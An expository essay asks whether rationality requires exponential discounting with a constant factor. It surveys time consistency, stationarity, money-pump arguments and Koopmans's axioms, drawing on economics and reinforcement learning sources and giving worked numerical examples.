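# Is a Constant Discount Factor a Requirement of Rationality?

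## What is a constant discount factor, and what would it mean to require one?

A discount factor is a number that measures how much an agent cares today about what happens later. The agent multiplies the value of everything from the next period on by that number, then adds the result to the value of the present. If the number is the same at every step, it is a constant discount factor, usually written γ. Economists call this exponential discounting, because an outcome n steps away is weighted by γⁿ, which shrinks as n grows. They use it to model saving and to judge public projects, and it is also standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Whether a rational agent has to discount in this way depends on which part of the practice one means.

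The formula applies to a stream, meaning a sequence of outcomes, one for each period and usually without end. Write c₀ for the present outcome, c₁ for the next, and so on, and let u(c) be the utility of an outcome, a number for how good it is in its own period. The value of the whole stream is then

U = u(c₀) + γu(c₁) + γ²u(c₂) + γ³u(c₃) + …

Suppose an agent can have 10 units of utility now or 12 units two periods from now, and nothing in any other period. With γ = 0.9 the later option is worth 0.81 × 12 = 9.72, so the agent takes the 10. With γ = 0.95 it is worth about 10.83, so the agent waits. The choice of γ matters more over longer delays. An outcome fifty periods away keeps about 60 per cent of its weight at γ = 0.99, but only about half of one per cent at γ = 0.9. A stream that gives 1 unit of utility in every period for ever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ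 = 0.99. When γ is close to one, small changes in it have a large effect on this value. Moving γ from 0.990 to 0.991 raises it by more than 10 per cent, as Pitis pointed out in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Economists often quote a discount rate ρ instead of the factor, with γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so γ = 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11 per cent per period.

The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed the formula in 1937, in a short article called "A Note on Measurement of Utility". He wanted to infer from a person's behaviour how much one gain in utility exceeds another. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that discounting was a means to that end. Samuelson's method was to observe how someone spreads a sum of money over time, which required a rule for comparing utility at different dates. He took the rate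 to be constant "for simplicity" and "in the first instance", but, as Fievet notes, the article never considers another case. Near the end, he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a total of this form. He did not offer the formula as a norm either. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, quote his statement that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed". They attribute the formula's later dominance largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest.

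### Reasons for giving later outcomes less weight

People may care less about a later outcome for many reasons, including that it is less certain, that it is less useful, or simply that it comes later. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for caring less for any such reason, and "time preference" for preferring utility now over utility later. Philosophers usually use "pure time preference" for giving an outcome less weight only because of its date. One can isolate this preference by asking how a person would trade a little consumption this year against a little next year if both years were equally prosperous and equally sure to come.

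The risk of death produces the same arithmetic without any such preference. Suppose an agent survives each period with probability 0.9 and cares about nothing after its death. Its chance of surviving to collect a reward t periods away is 0.9 to the power t, so its expected total of undiscounted rewards equals the discounted sum with γ = 0.9. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give this as the philosophical justification for a constant factor. It holds only if the risk is the same in every period and the agent knows its size, but human mortality is low in early adulthood and then climbs steeply. In *Why wait?*, a comparison of discounting across biology, economics and machine learning, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) explain that if the agent is unsure how large the risk is, averaging over the possibilities gives a discount rate that falls with delay. They also report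 that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those that experimenters measure in people and animals, so the risk of death cannot fully explain human impatience.

Interest is a reason to discount future money. At 5 per cent, 100 pounds today becomes 105 in a year, so someone who is indifferent between 100 pounds now and 105 next year may have no time preference. The same reason applies to anything one can lend or invest, but not to well-being itself.

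Diminishing usefulness matters most in public policy. If people will be richer later, an extra pound will help them less then than it does now. In the standard economic model, the discount rate on consumption is ρ + ηg, where ρ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how fast the usefulness of an extra unit falls as consumption rises. With ρ at zero, η at 2 and growth of 2 per cent a year, the rate on consumption is 4 per cent, even though a unit of well-being counts the same in every year. If consumption shrinks, g is negative and the formula puts more weight on later consumption. Tarsney's *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* (2017) therefore separates ethical arguments for pure time preference from economic arguments in which time is only a proxy for growth and its effects.

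A claim about the discount factor γ means little unless we know what γ multiplies. If a model already includes the risk of death in its probabilities and the effect of growth in its utilities, any further discounting must reflect pure time preference or the modeller's convenience.

### Lotteries and the utility that ranks them

Most plans have uncertain results, so a theory of planning has to cover lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The usual starting point is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which rests on four conditions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates some of them with an apple, a banana and a piece of chocolate. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out cycles of preference. Independence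 means that an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip that yields an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that yields a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, provided both coins have the same chance of heads. Continuity means that if the banana ranks between the other two, some gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if, for some utility function, the agent ranks every lottery by its expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. The only changes to that function that preserve the agent's preferences over all lotteries are positive affine ones, which multiply every utility by the same positive number and add the same constant to each. Suppose chocolate has utility 0, the banana 60 and the apple 100. The agent is then indifferent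 between the banana and a 60 per cent chance of the apple with chocolate otherwise. Doubling each utility and adding 30 gives 30, 150 and 230, and the agent is still indifferent at 60 per cent. Squaring the original utilities keeps the order of the three foods but moves the point of indifference to 36 per cent, which describes an agent with different preferences.

Proofs that derive a discount factor from axioms depend on this uniqueness. Hold today's outcome fixed and consider lotteries over everything that comes after it. The utility of the whole plan ranks those lotteries, and so does the utility of the remainder taken by itself. If the two rankings agree, each utility must be a positive affine change of the other, so that

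U(today, remainder) = α + β × U(remainder), with β above zero.

The number β is the discount factor. The theorem leaves open whether α and β depend on what happens today, and it sets no upper limit on β.

### States, actions and the Bellman equation

Computer scientists pose the problem for an agent that acts. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action, and the two together fix the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule that determines which action to take in each situation, and a trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions. A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds a reward R(s,a) for each state s and action a, and a constant discount factor γ. The value V(s) of following a policy from state s is the expected discounted sum of the rewards. One can also write it one step at a time, in a form named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

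V(s) = R(s,a) + γ × (expected value of V at the next state),

where a is the action that the policy picks in s. The Bellman equation lets an algorithm work out the value of an endless future from one-step calculations, and most of reinforcement learning builds on it.

If a machine earns 1 in each period and then breaks down for good with probability 0.1, its undiscounted value while it works satisfies V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10. A machine that never breaks has the same value at γ = 0.9. A designer who applies γ = 0.9 to the first machine to account for its breakdown risk counts that risk twice, so the equation becomes V = 1 + 0.81V and the value drops to about 5.3.

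### Four claims in one

The statement that rationality requires a constant discount factor combines four claims, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others.

*Value adds up over periods.* In the discounted sum, an outcome's contribution does not depend on its neighbours. Frederick and colleagues note that a person's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight should then not depend on where that person ate yesterday, and that nobody may prefer a steady life to a turbulent one with the same discounted total. They find no compelling rationale for the first of these requirements, and Samuelson himself later wrote that yesterday's wine can affect today's choice between wine and milk. The independence condition for lotteries does not justify adding value over periods, because it concerns outcomes of which only one will happen, while the outcomes in a stream all happen.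 Bowling and colleagues show that, given only the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, one can always define the reward at each step as the change in utility that the step brings. Such rewards add up trivially, but each may depend on the entire history, so the substantive assumption is that the reward for a step depends on that step alone.

*The factor is the same at every date.* Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, split this claim again, into two properties. Let D(s,t) be the weight that an agent at date s puts on a payoff at date t. The first property is that the weights multiply, so that D(s,t) = D(s,u) × D(u,t) for any date u in between. The second is that they depend only on the delay t − s. Under mild technical conditions, the two properties together give exponential discounting, but neither does so alone. An agent that gives full weight to every reward before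 a fixed retirement date and none afterwards has weights that multiply, but its one-step factor falls from 1 to 0 at that date. In hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists often fit to human choices, the weights depend only on the delay but don't multiply. If the weight on a payoff t periods away is 1/(1 + t), the factors for successive steps are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The usual argument for requiring the same factor at each step is time consistency, which means that a plan judged best now still looks best when its later steps arrive.

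*The factor is the same in every state and after every action.* A factor can vary with the state or action even if it does not depend on time. In a game that ends, for instance, a designer can set it to 1 during play and to 0 at the final move. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition to the original four and obtain additive rewards, but with a factor that may differ from one transition to the next. A single fixed factor requires a further assumption, and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) introduces a separate axiom for it, Fixed Discount Indifference.

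*The factor is below one.* With γ = 1, the discounted sum of an endless stream may be infinite, but such streams can still be compared in other ways. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) gives axioms for ranking them when γ = 1. One familiar method, comparing long-run average rewards, ranks two streams as equal if they differ only in their first thousand periods, and Jonsson's axioms characterise finer criteria. If the factor varies by state, it need not be below one in every state. A result by the economists Stachurski and Zhang, summarised in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), requires only that it be below one on average in the long run.

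Showing that rationality *requires* a constant factor means showing that every agent without one is making a mistake, whereas one coherent agent that discounts this way is enough to show that rationality *permits* it. Much of the case for γ in machine learning is practical. When rewards are bounded, a factor below one keeps every sum finite, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists lower approximation error and less variance from distant rewards among its benefits. These are good reasons for an engineer to adopt the factor, but they have no bearing on whether an agent with other preferences is irrational. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces the difference in outlook to two research cultures: economists try to find out what people's objectives are, while engineers typically take the objective as given and ask whether they can compute a good policy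 for it. It is fairly easy to show that rationality permits a constant factor. Pitis proved that the preferences of any standard MDP satisfy seven axioms for rational planning. Pitis also found that the converse, which would make the constant factor a requirement of those axioms, is false.

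## Does sticking to a plan require exponential discounting?

The usual argument for a constant discount factor starts from people who abandon their plans although they have learned nothing new. For example, suppose an agent has hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay in days, and utility equals money. Offered 100 pounds today or 110 tomorrow, it takes the 100, because the 110 is worth only 110/2 = 55. If both payments are 30 days further away, the 100 is worth 100/31, about 3.23, and the 110 is worth 110/32, about 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. But if it still weights payments by their delay when day 30 comes, it will again compare 100 with 55 and take the 100. Its preference switches nine days before the smaller payment is due, when each option is worth exactly 10.

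An exponential discounter can't reverse its preference this way. With a daily discount factor γ, it compares 100 with 110γ, and delaying both payments by 30 days multiplies both values by γ³⁰, so their order doesn't change. It waits for the 110 in both cases if γ is above 10/11 and in neither case if γ is below 10/11.

### Strotz's result and its premise

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who reconsiders a plan will confirm it. In his model, a person spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period, with no uncertainty. When planning at date τ, the person weights utility at date t by λ(t − τ). The best plan makes the weighted utility of one more unit equal at all dates, since otherwise shifting a little consumption between dates would improve it. At a later date, the person solves the problem again for the remaining stock,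 with the weights now measured from that date. Strotz showed that the new plan agrees with the old one, whenever the person reconsiders, only if λ changes at a constant proportional rate, which means λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k. He called this the harmony case. In his example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

The result assumes that the discount depends on how far away a date is, not on which date it is. Strotz stated this premise in his introduction and called it "crucial". He gave the example of drinking champagne next September 26. A person may give that pleasure a certain weight because it is so many months away, or because September 26 is their birthday. In the first case the weight may change as the day approaches, but in the second there is no reason for it to change. Strotz let the calendar date affect the utility of consumption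 but not the discount.

Later summaries often omit the premise. For instance, *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* credits Strotz with showing that discount rates that vary over time imply dynamically inconsistent preferences. The next result shows that this is false without the premise.

Strotz also did not think that reason demands the harmony case. He wrote that there is "nothing patently irrational" about a person in an "intertemporal tussle" with himself, as long as he accounts for it when he plans. He guessed that most people are born with discount functions that overvalue the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate.

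### Which weights allow an agent to keep its plans

Lattimore and Hutter dropped the premise and asked which weights are time-consistent in general. As before, let D(k,t) be the weight that an agent at date k puts on a reward at date t. The agent values a policy by adding up its expected rewards with these weights, so the theorem takes for granted that value adds up over periods. Its discounting is time-consistent if, in every possible environment, the policy that looks best from date 1 also looks best from each later date. According to their theorem, this is so exactly when, for every later date k, there is a number αₖ such that

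D(k,t) = αₖ × D(1,t) for every t from k onwards.

The agent's later weights on the remaining dates must all be the same multiple of its original weights. The agent can care more or less about those dates overall, but it must trade them off against each other at the same rates as before.

One half of the proof is that multiplying all the weights on remaining rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies, because it multiplies the value of every policy from that point on by that same number.

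For the other half, consider an environment with a single choice between a reward r₁ at date t₁ and a reward r₂ at a later date t₂, both after date k. Choose the sizes of the rewards so that the agent is exactly indifferent at date 1, which means D(1,t₁) × r₁ = D(1,t₂) × r₂. A consistent agent must also be indifferent at date k. If it strictly preferred r₁ at date k, then after a tiny increase in r₂ it would plan at date 1 to take r₂ but still choose r₁ at date k, breaking its plan. So the ratio of D(k,t₁) to D(k,t₂) must equal the ratio of D(1,t₁) to D(1,t₂). The same is true of t₂ and any third date t₃, and because both pairs include t₂, the same multiple αₖ must apply to all three dates. Repeating this step covers every remaining date with a positive weight. A date with zero weight at date 1 must also have zero weight at date k, and vice versa, because otherwise the agent would start or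 stop caring about that date partway through.

The hyperbolic agent fails this test. At date 1 it gives rewards at dates 2, 3 and 4 the weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and at date 2 it gives them 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The weight on the date 2 reward doubles, while the weight on the date 3 reward grows by half and the weight on the date 4 reward by a third.

Exponential discounting follows if we add Strotz's premise that weights depend only on delay. Let w(n) be the weight on a reward n periods away, with w(0) = 1. A reward at date t is t − 1 periods away at date 1 and t − 2 periods away at date 2, so the theorem requires w(n) = α₂ × w(n + 1) for every delay n. Each weight is therefore the previous one multiplied by γ = 1/α₂, which gives w(n) = γⁿ.

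Without the premise, an agent can start with any weights at date 1 and be time-consistent, as long as it never revises them. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, apart from a change of scale, every time-consistent agent can be described this way. One example is an agent with weights 1/(1 + t), where t counts days from a fixed date, say 1 January, rather than from the present. On 1 January it behaves like the hyperbolic agent above, taking 100 today over 110 tomorrow but preferring 110 on day 31 to 100 on day 30. When day 30 arrives, the weights on the two payments are still 1/31 and 1/32, so it waits for the 110 as planned.

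Lattimore and Hutter compare two agents that ignore rewards beyond some point. The first has a fixed lifetime, like the earlier agent with a retirement date. Its weights never change, so it is consistent, but its designer has to know the lifetime in advance. The second always looks the same distance ahead. In their example, it cares equally about the current step and the next one, and not at all about later steps.

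They put this two-step agent in an environment where it can collect a reward once, at any step, and the reward at step t is t/(t + 1). It receives nothing while it waits. At step 1 it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits, intending to collect at step 2. At step 2 it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next step, so it waits again. The same thing happens at every later step, so it never collects the reward. A fixed-lifetime agent with ten steps to live waits until the tenth and collects 10/11. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 at step 3, because a reward of 4/5 one step later is worth only 0.72 to it.

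The problem is partly due to the environment. An agent with γ = 1 is consistent, but it also has no best time to collect, because waiting one more step always brings more. Lattimore and Hutter also note that programs for games such as chess commonly search to a fixed depth, as the two-step agent does, and that this seldom causes serious problems, presumably because few games reward endless delay.

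They also prove that small inconsistencies do little damage. The agent's loss is the gap, measured by its original weights, between the best plan and what it actually does. This loss is at most the sum of the step-to-step changes in its weights, plus the difference between its first weights and its weights at the point after which rewards hardly matter. Rounding errors in an exponential discounter's weights therefore cause very little loss, as does ignoring everything beyond a sufficiently distant horizon.

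### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

The fixed-date agent shows that a reversal on paper is different from a broken plan. *Time Consistency* (Halevy 2015) distinguishes three properties of preferences over dated payments. Preferences are *stationary* if, on a given day, the agent's ranking of two payments doesn't change when both are moved by the same number of days. They are *time-invariant* if the agent ranks payments by their delay from the present in the same way every day. They are *time-consistent* if the agent's ranking of two payments on fixed dates is the same whenever one asks. Stationarity can be tested in one sitting, but testing the other two requires comparing answers from different days. The economist Tjalling Koopmans made a version of stationarity for whole streams one of his axioms.

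Halevy proves that any two of the properties imply the third. Suppose that on day 0 an agent is indifferent between 100 that day and 105 a day later. If its preferences are time-invariant, then on day 30 it will be indifferent between 100 that day and 105 on day 31. If they are also time-consistent, it must already be indifferent between those two payments on day 0. Delaying both payments by 30 days therefore doesn't change its preference, which is stationarity. The other two cases work in the same way. The proof is more general than Lattimore and Hutter's in that it does not assume that value adds up over periods, but it concerns single payments, not streams.

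It follows that an agent has all three properties, exactly one of them, or none.

| Agent | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant factor | yes | yes | yes |
| Weights 1/(1 + t), counted from the present | no | yes | no |
| Weights 1/(1 + t), counted from a fixed date | no | no | yes |
| Daily factor of 0.95 when planning before day 30, and 0.9 from then on | yes | no | no |

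The last agent breaks its plans even though its weights aren't hyperbolic. Before day 30, it values 110 on day 31 as much as 104.5 on day 30, so it plans to wait for the 110 rather than take 100 on day 30. When day 30 comes, it values the 110 at only 99, so it takes the 100.

Halevy looked for all of these patterns among economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students chose between $100 and a sum of $99 to $110 one week later, both when the earlier payment was immediate and when it was four weeks away. Four weeks later, they chose again. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 made time-consistent choices, though 15 of them made choices that were not stationary. Of the 61 inconsistent students, only 12 fitted the textbook account, in which preferences are time-invariant but not stationary, and just 3 of those were more impatient about immediate payments than about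 distant ones. Another 25 made stationary choices but changed their preferences between the two sessions. Allowing for indifference between neighbouring amounts raises the number of consistent students to 70.

Halevy suggests two reasons why preferences changed with the date. A student may at first doubt that the experimenter will pay, and a student short of cash may need money urgently one week but not another. Of the 25 students who took every immediate payment in at least one of the two sessions, only 4 had time-invariant preferences. The experiment used money, which people can borrow or save, so it is weaker evidence about how they discount well-being. But it shows that it is unsafe to infer a broken plan from a reversal in one sitting.

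The same split appears in the two properties that Ko and Huh use to classify discounting. The first, that weights multiply, is another form of Lattimore and Hutter's condition. If D(1,t) = D(1,k) × D(k,t), then D(k,t) is D(1,t) divided by D(1,k), which doesn't depend on t and so serves as αₖ. The second, that weights depend only on delay, is Strotz's premise, and exponential discounting needs both properties.

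Ko and Huh examine how each property affects computation. If the weights multiply but also depend on the date, the Bellman equation still works, but the best action in a given state may differ between dates, so methods that compute a single fixed policy no longer apply. If the weights depend only on delay but don't multiply, the Bellman equation fails. In general, no plan then stays optimal, and the problem becomes finding an equilibrium among the agent's selves at different dates. Ko and Huh's method avoids the Bellman equation, and they report that it handles both kinds of discounting more accurately than the standard solvers.

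Terms in this area are used inconsistently. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system that learns rewards for robots, derives exponential discounting from a principle it calls "time-consistency". This principle requires an extra delay to reduce the weight by the same proportion however long the delay is already, or D(τ + Δ)/D(τ) = D(Δ). In Halevy's terms this is stationarity. Because D depends only on the delay, the notation already includes the premise that dates don't matter. The algebra is correct, and the premise causes no problem for a robot that uses one discount function at every moment. But the fixed-lifetime agent violates the equation and still never departs from a plan.

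### Can a trader exploit an inconsistent agent?

Describing some agents as inconsistent doesn't show that they are irrational. To show that, many people appeal to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent with less than it had, even though it wanted to make each one.

Suppose the hyperbolic agent owns a claim to 100 pounds on day 30. On day 0 a trader offers to replace it with a claim to 110 pounds on day 31, for a fee of 20 pence. The exchange raises the claim's present value to the agent from 3.23 to 3.44 pounds, so the agent pays. On day 30 the trader offers 100 pounds that day in place of the 110 on day 31, for a fee of 40 pounds. The agent values the 110 pounds at 55, which is less than the 60 it would have after the fee, so it accepts. It ends up with 60 pounds on day 30 instead of 100, and it has also paid the 20 pence. An agent with a constant discount factor would not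 accept both trades, because no value of γ makes both attractive.

The money pump argument does not apply to every agent without a constant discount factor. The agent that counts its days from 1 January makes the first exchange but turns down the second. The money pump is therefore at most an argument against inconsistency.

Even that depends on what the agent knows. According to Rabinowicz in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, an argument of this kind has to show that the agent will act to its own guaranteed disadvantage and that the person exploiting it knows no more than it does. Our trader plans the second offer from the start and knows how the agent will respond. An agent with the same knowledge would see on day 0 that the first exchange leads to 60 pounds on day 30, whereas keeping the claim leads to 100, so it would keep the claim.

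Foresight doesn't protect an agent from every money pump. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* describes one that works on an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though the agent reasons backwards from the last trade. That agent's preferences are cyclic at a single moment. The hyperbolic agent has no cycles in its ranking on any given day, but its rankings on different days conflict, so a pump built on cyclic preferences doesn't automatically work on it.

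An agent without foresight can ruin itself even when no trader exploits it. Huang and Nguyen-Huu (2015), in *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*, describe a smoker with a fixed lifetime who gives a cost s units of time away the weight 1/(1 + s). The cost of quitting grows over time in proportion to e^(s/2), and a smoker who never quits incurs the final cost in a painful death. If quitting now costs 1, quitting one unit later costs about 1.65, which the smoker discounts to 0.82. This is the lowest discounted cost available, so the smoker resolves to quit one unit from now. The same calculation applies at every later moment until the last unit of life, when waiting until the end has the lowest discounted cost. The smoker therefore keeps putting off quitting, each time wrongly believing that the new resolution will hold. With ten units to live, the smoker finally incurs a cost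 of about 148. Even discounted from the start, this is 13.5, compared with 1 for quitting at once.

Competition among traders is another safeguard against exploitation. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) models consumers who may have any preferences that are separable over time and any beliefs about their own future behaviour. In this model, a monopolist could exploit some of them, but competition makes this unprofitable. An earlier version (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) adds that when trading is costly, such exploitation is plausible only if people misjudge how they will behave later. The protection depends on the assumptions about preferences. According to *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, a consumer whose tastes change is in general open to a money pump.

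An agent can also bind itself. Strotz took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus has his crew tie him down and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. His everyday examples include savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to have his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. If the agent with the 100-pound claim could sign away its right to trade on day 30, it would exchange the claim on day 0 and collect 110. Strotz was puzzled that people don't commit themselves more often. He attributed this to uncertainty, since someone who doesn't know what the future will bring also values keeping options open.

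Strotz advised people who cannot commit to a plan to choose the best one that they will actually follow. Lattimore and Hutter treat this as a game with a different player at each step, and they prove that the game always has an equilibrium in their setting. One of their examples shows that an agent can foresee its later choices and still be unable to follow the plan it prefers. At step 1 the agent can take a reward of 4 and finish. Otherwise it receives 1 and moves on to step 2, where it can take 3 and finish, or take 1 and then receive 3 at step 3. At step 1 it weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2, so the options are worth 8, 5 and 9, and it prefers the last. But at step 2 it will weight the remaining steps 3 and 1, so it will take the 3 immediately, which will then be worth 9 to it, compared with 6 for the longer route. The agent foresees this and takes the 4 at step 1.

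No one has exploited this agent, and it has made no prediction errors. Yet at step 1 it would have preferred the long route, by 9 to 8, and at step 2 it would have preferred the long route, worth 6, to having already finished, worth nothing. At both steps, it prefers something it could have had to what it gets. This seems a better objection to inconsistency than the money pump, because the agent's own foresight produces the loss. Lattimore and Hutter also object that the game may have several equilibria. For instance, the two-step agent can settle on collecting at odd steps or at even steps, and its weights alone do not determine which.

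An agent that could choose its weights would have reason to avoid these disadvantages, but it is less clear that they make inconsistent weights irrational for an agent that already has them. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that a fully forward-looking agent cannot be time-consistent, by which they mean an agent that cares about its overall well-being in every future period and not just its momentary utility then. For example, if an agent's well-being each day is that day's utility plus 0.5 times the next day's well-being plus 0.1 times the well-being of the day after that, then today it gives tomorrow's utility a weight of 0.5. It gives the utility of the day after tomorrow a weight of 0.35, of which 0.25 comes through tomorrow's well-being and 0.1 is direct. A time-consistent agent with the same first weight would give it 0.25. In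 the exponential model, the agent cares directly about the next period's well-being and about later periods' well-being only through it. Those who hold that rationality requires consistency would have to explain why it is irrational to care directly about well-being the day after tomorrow.

### Is time invariance itself a demand of reason?

Even if rationality required time consistency, deriving a constant discount factor would also require time invariance. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone who would like wine on day 10. This preference is not stationary, because it is about a particular day, but it is consistent, because the person wants the same thing on day 3 and on day 9. Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity. He therefore doubts the "apparently harmless" assumption used to derive stationarity from time consistency,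 which in Halevy's proof is time invariance. Someone with time-invariant preferences who wants wine in ten days would tomorrow want it on day 11.

One can argue for time invariance on the grounds that a date by itself is no reason for anything. The agent that counts from 1 January has a one-step factor of 1/2 on the first day and about 0.99 a hundred days later, and only the calendar explains its greater patience. This looks arbitrary, but it isn't incoherent, and it never causes the agent's plans to fail. A defender of the constant factor also has to be careful about calling it arbitrary, because a γ that expresses pure time preference gives weight to delay by itself.

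Millner and Heal reach a similar conclusion about societies in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*. They argue that a society's preferences can be time consistent if they need not be time invariant, and they judge time-invariant social preferences to be "often normatively and descriptively problematic".

A second defence is to describe the outcomes more fully. Champagne on one's birthday is a different outcome from champagne on an ordinary day, so the birthday belongs in the utility function and the discount factor can stay constant. Strotz's model works in this way. But the same move works for every consistent agent. For any original weights D(1,t) and any γ above zero, we can define a new utility for date t as the old one multiplied by D(1,t)/γᵗ. Discounting the new utilities by γᵗ then gives exactly the old values. The fixed-lifetime agent, for example,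 becomes an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 whose utility from the same reward grows by about 11 per cent a period until it drops to zero. So if utility may depend on the date in any way, requiring a constant factor rules out no consistent agent. It can rule some out only if there are limits on what may go into the utility function, and a rule that excludes the date is time invariance again.

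A more plausible principle is that an agent in the same circumstances should rank its options in the same way, whatever the date. This would allow for Halevy's students who were short of cash in one session and not in the other, and for an agent whose patience changes as its known end approaches, because something besides the date has changed. It would still rule out the agent that counts from 1 January. But the principle does not require a constant factor, since a factor that depends on the agent's state also satisfies it. Such a factor is also consistent. The weight on a later reward is the product of the factors along the way, so the steps already taken multiply the weight of every remaining reward by the same amount and don't change how those rewards rank.

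## What do Koopmans's axioms for riskless streams establish?

Neither Samuelson nor the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who had discounted in the same way in 1928, regarded exponential discounting as a norm. *Temporal neutrality implies exponential temporal discounting* notes that within a few decades it still became the accepted way for a rational agent to discount, and credits the change to proofs by Strotz, Koopmans and Kelvin Lancaster. Strotz assumed that value adds up over periods. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, instead imposed conditions on the ranking of whole streams, with no uncertainty, and derived the form their utility must take.

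### The five postulates

Here (a, x) is the stream that begins with outcome a and continues with the stream x, and U(x) is the utility of x. Without lotteries, U only has to rank streams in order of preference. So if U is never negative, U² represents the same preferences.

1. *Continuity.* If two streams differ only slightly in every period, their utilities differ only slightly. The distance between two streams is the largest gap between them in any one period.
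2. *Sensitivity.* The present sometimes matters: there are outcomes a and b and a stream x for which U(a, x) and U(b, x) differ.
3. *Independence.* The ranking of present outcomes does not depend on the future, so if U(a, x) ≥ U(b, x), then U(a, y) ≥ U(b, y). Nor does the ranking of futures depend on the present, so if U(a, x) ≥ U(a, y), then U(b, x) ≥ U(b, y).
4. *Stationarity.* U(a, x) ≥ U(a, y) exactly when U(x) ≥ U(y). One can drop a shared first outcome and move everything else forward by a period.
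5. *Extreme streams.* There is a best stream and a worst one.

All five axioms concern rankings made at one moment, so they lead to time consistency only if preferences are also time-invariant, as Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden point out in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* (2009).

### How the aggregator arises

Becker and Boyd (2002), in *Recursive Utility*, a survey of the field, give a short proof that such preferences have a recursive utility. Choose any stream r as a reference and define the utility of a present outcome as u(a) = U(a, r). If u(a) = u(b), independence implies that a and b are equally good in front of every other stream too. So the present outcome affects U(a, x) only through u(a). If two futures x and y have the same utility, stationarity implies that (a, x) and (a, y) do as well, so the future affects U(a, x) only through U(x). There must then be a function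 W, the aggregator, such that

U(a, x) = W(u(a), U(x)).

The same W applies at every step, so the utility of a whole stream is W(u(c₀), W(u(c₁), W(u(c₂), …))). The discounted sum is the special case W(u, U) = u + γU, but the axioms so far do not require W to have this additive form.

In that special case γ is the slope of the aggregator, since one more unit of future utility adds γ units today. In general the slope can vary from stream to stream and with the scale chosen for U. Rescaling U doesn't change the slope on a constant stream (c, c, c, …), because the remainder has the same utility as the whole and any stretching of the scale cancels out. *Maximizing Stationary Utility in a Constant Technology* (Beals and Koopmans, 1967) takes the slope on constant streams, α(c), as the natural generalisation of the constant discount factor.

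They also find that α(c) is below one if W is smooth and strictly increasing in both arguments. Magill and Nishimura (1984), in *Impatience and Accumulation*, include a short proof. Let h(c) be the utility of receiving c for ever, so that h(c) = W(c, h(c)), with c now standing for its own utility. A small increase in c raises the right-hand side directly, at a rate W₁, and also through the future, at a rate α(c)h′(c). So h′(c) = W₁ + α(c)h′(c), or

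W₁ = (1 − α(c)) × h′(c).

If having more is better both in one period and forever, W₁ and h′(c) are positive, so α(c) must be less than one. With the aggregator c + 1.1U, the equation gives a constant stream the utility −10c, so a higher permanent income would be worse than a lower one.

### Impatience in some regions

Becker and Boyd report that Koopmans was surprised that his postulates implied impatience, because economists had treated it as a trait of human psychology. His abstract limits the claim to "certain broad classes of programs", where a program is a stream. Another of his results helps explain where impatience comes from. If one puts the same outcome a in front of any stream again and again, the utility of the resulting stream approaches that of receiving a for ever.

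Suppose a is better than b, and compare (a, b, a, a, …) with (b, a, a, a, …). The first stream is the second with an extra a in front. The second is worse than a for ever, so adding an a must improve it. If it did not, stationarity would imply that adding more a's didn't help either, and the utility could never rise towards that of a for ever. The agent therefore prefers to have a first. By the reverse argument, it prefers (a, b, b, b, …) to (b, a, b, b, …). By continuity, the agent is also impatient when the later periods are nearly as good as a for ever, or as b for ever.

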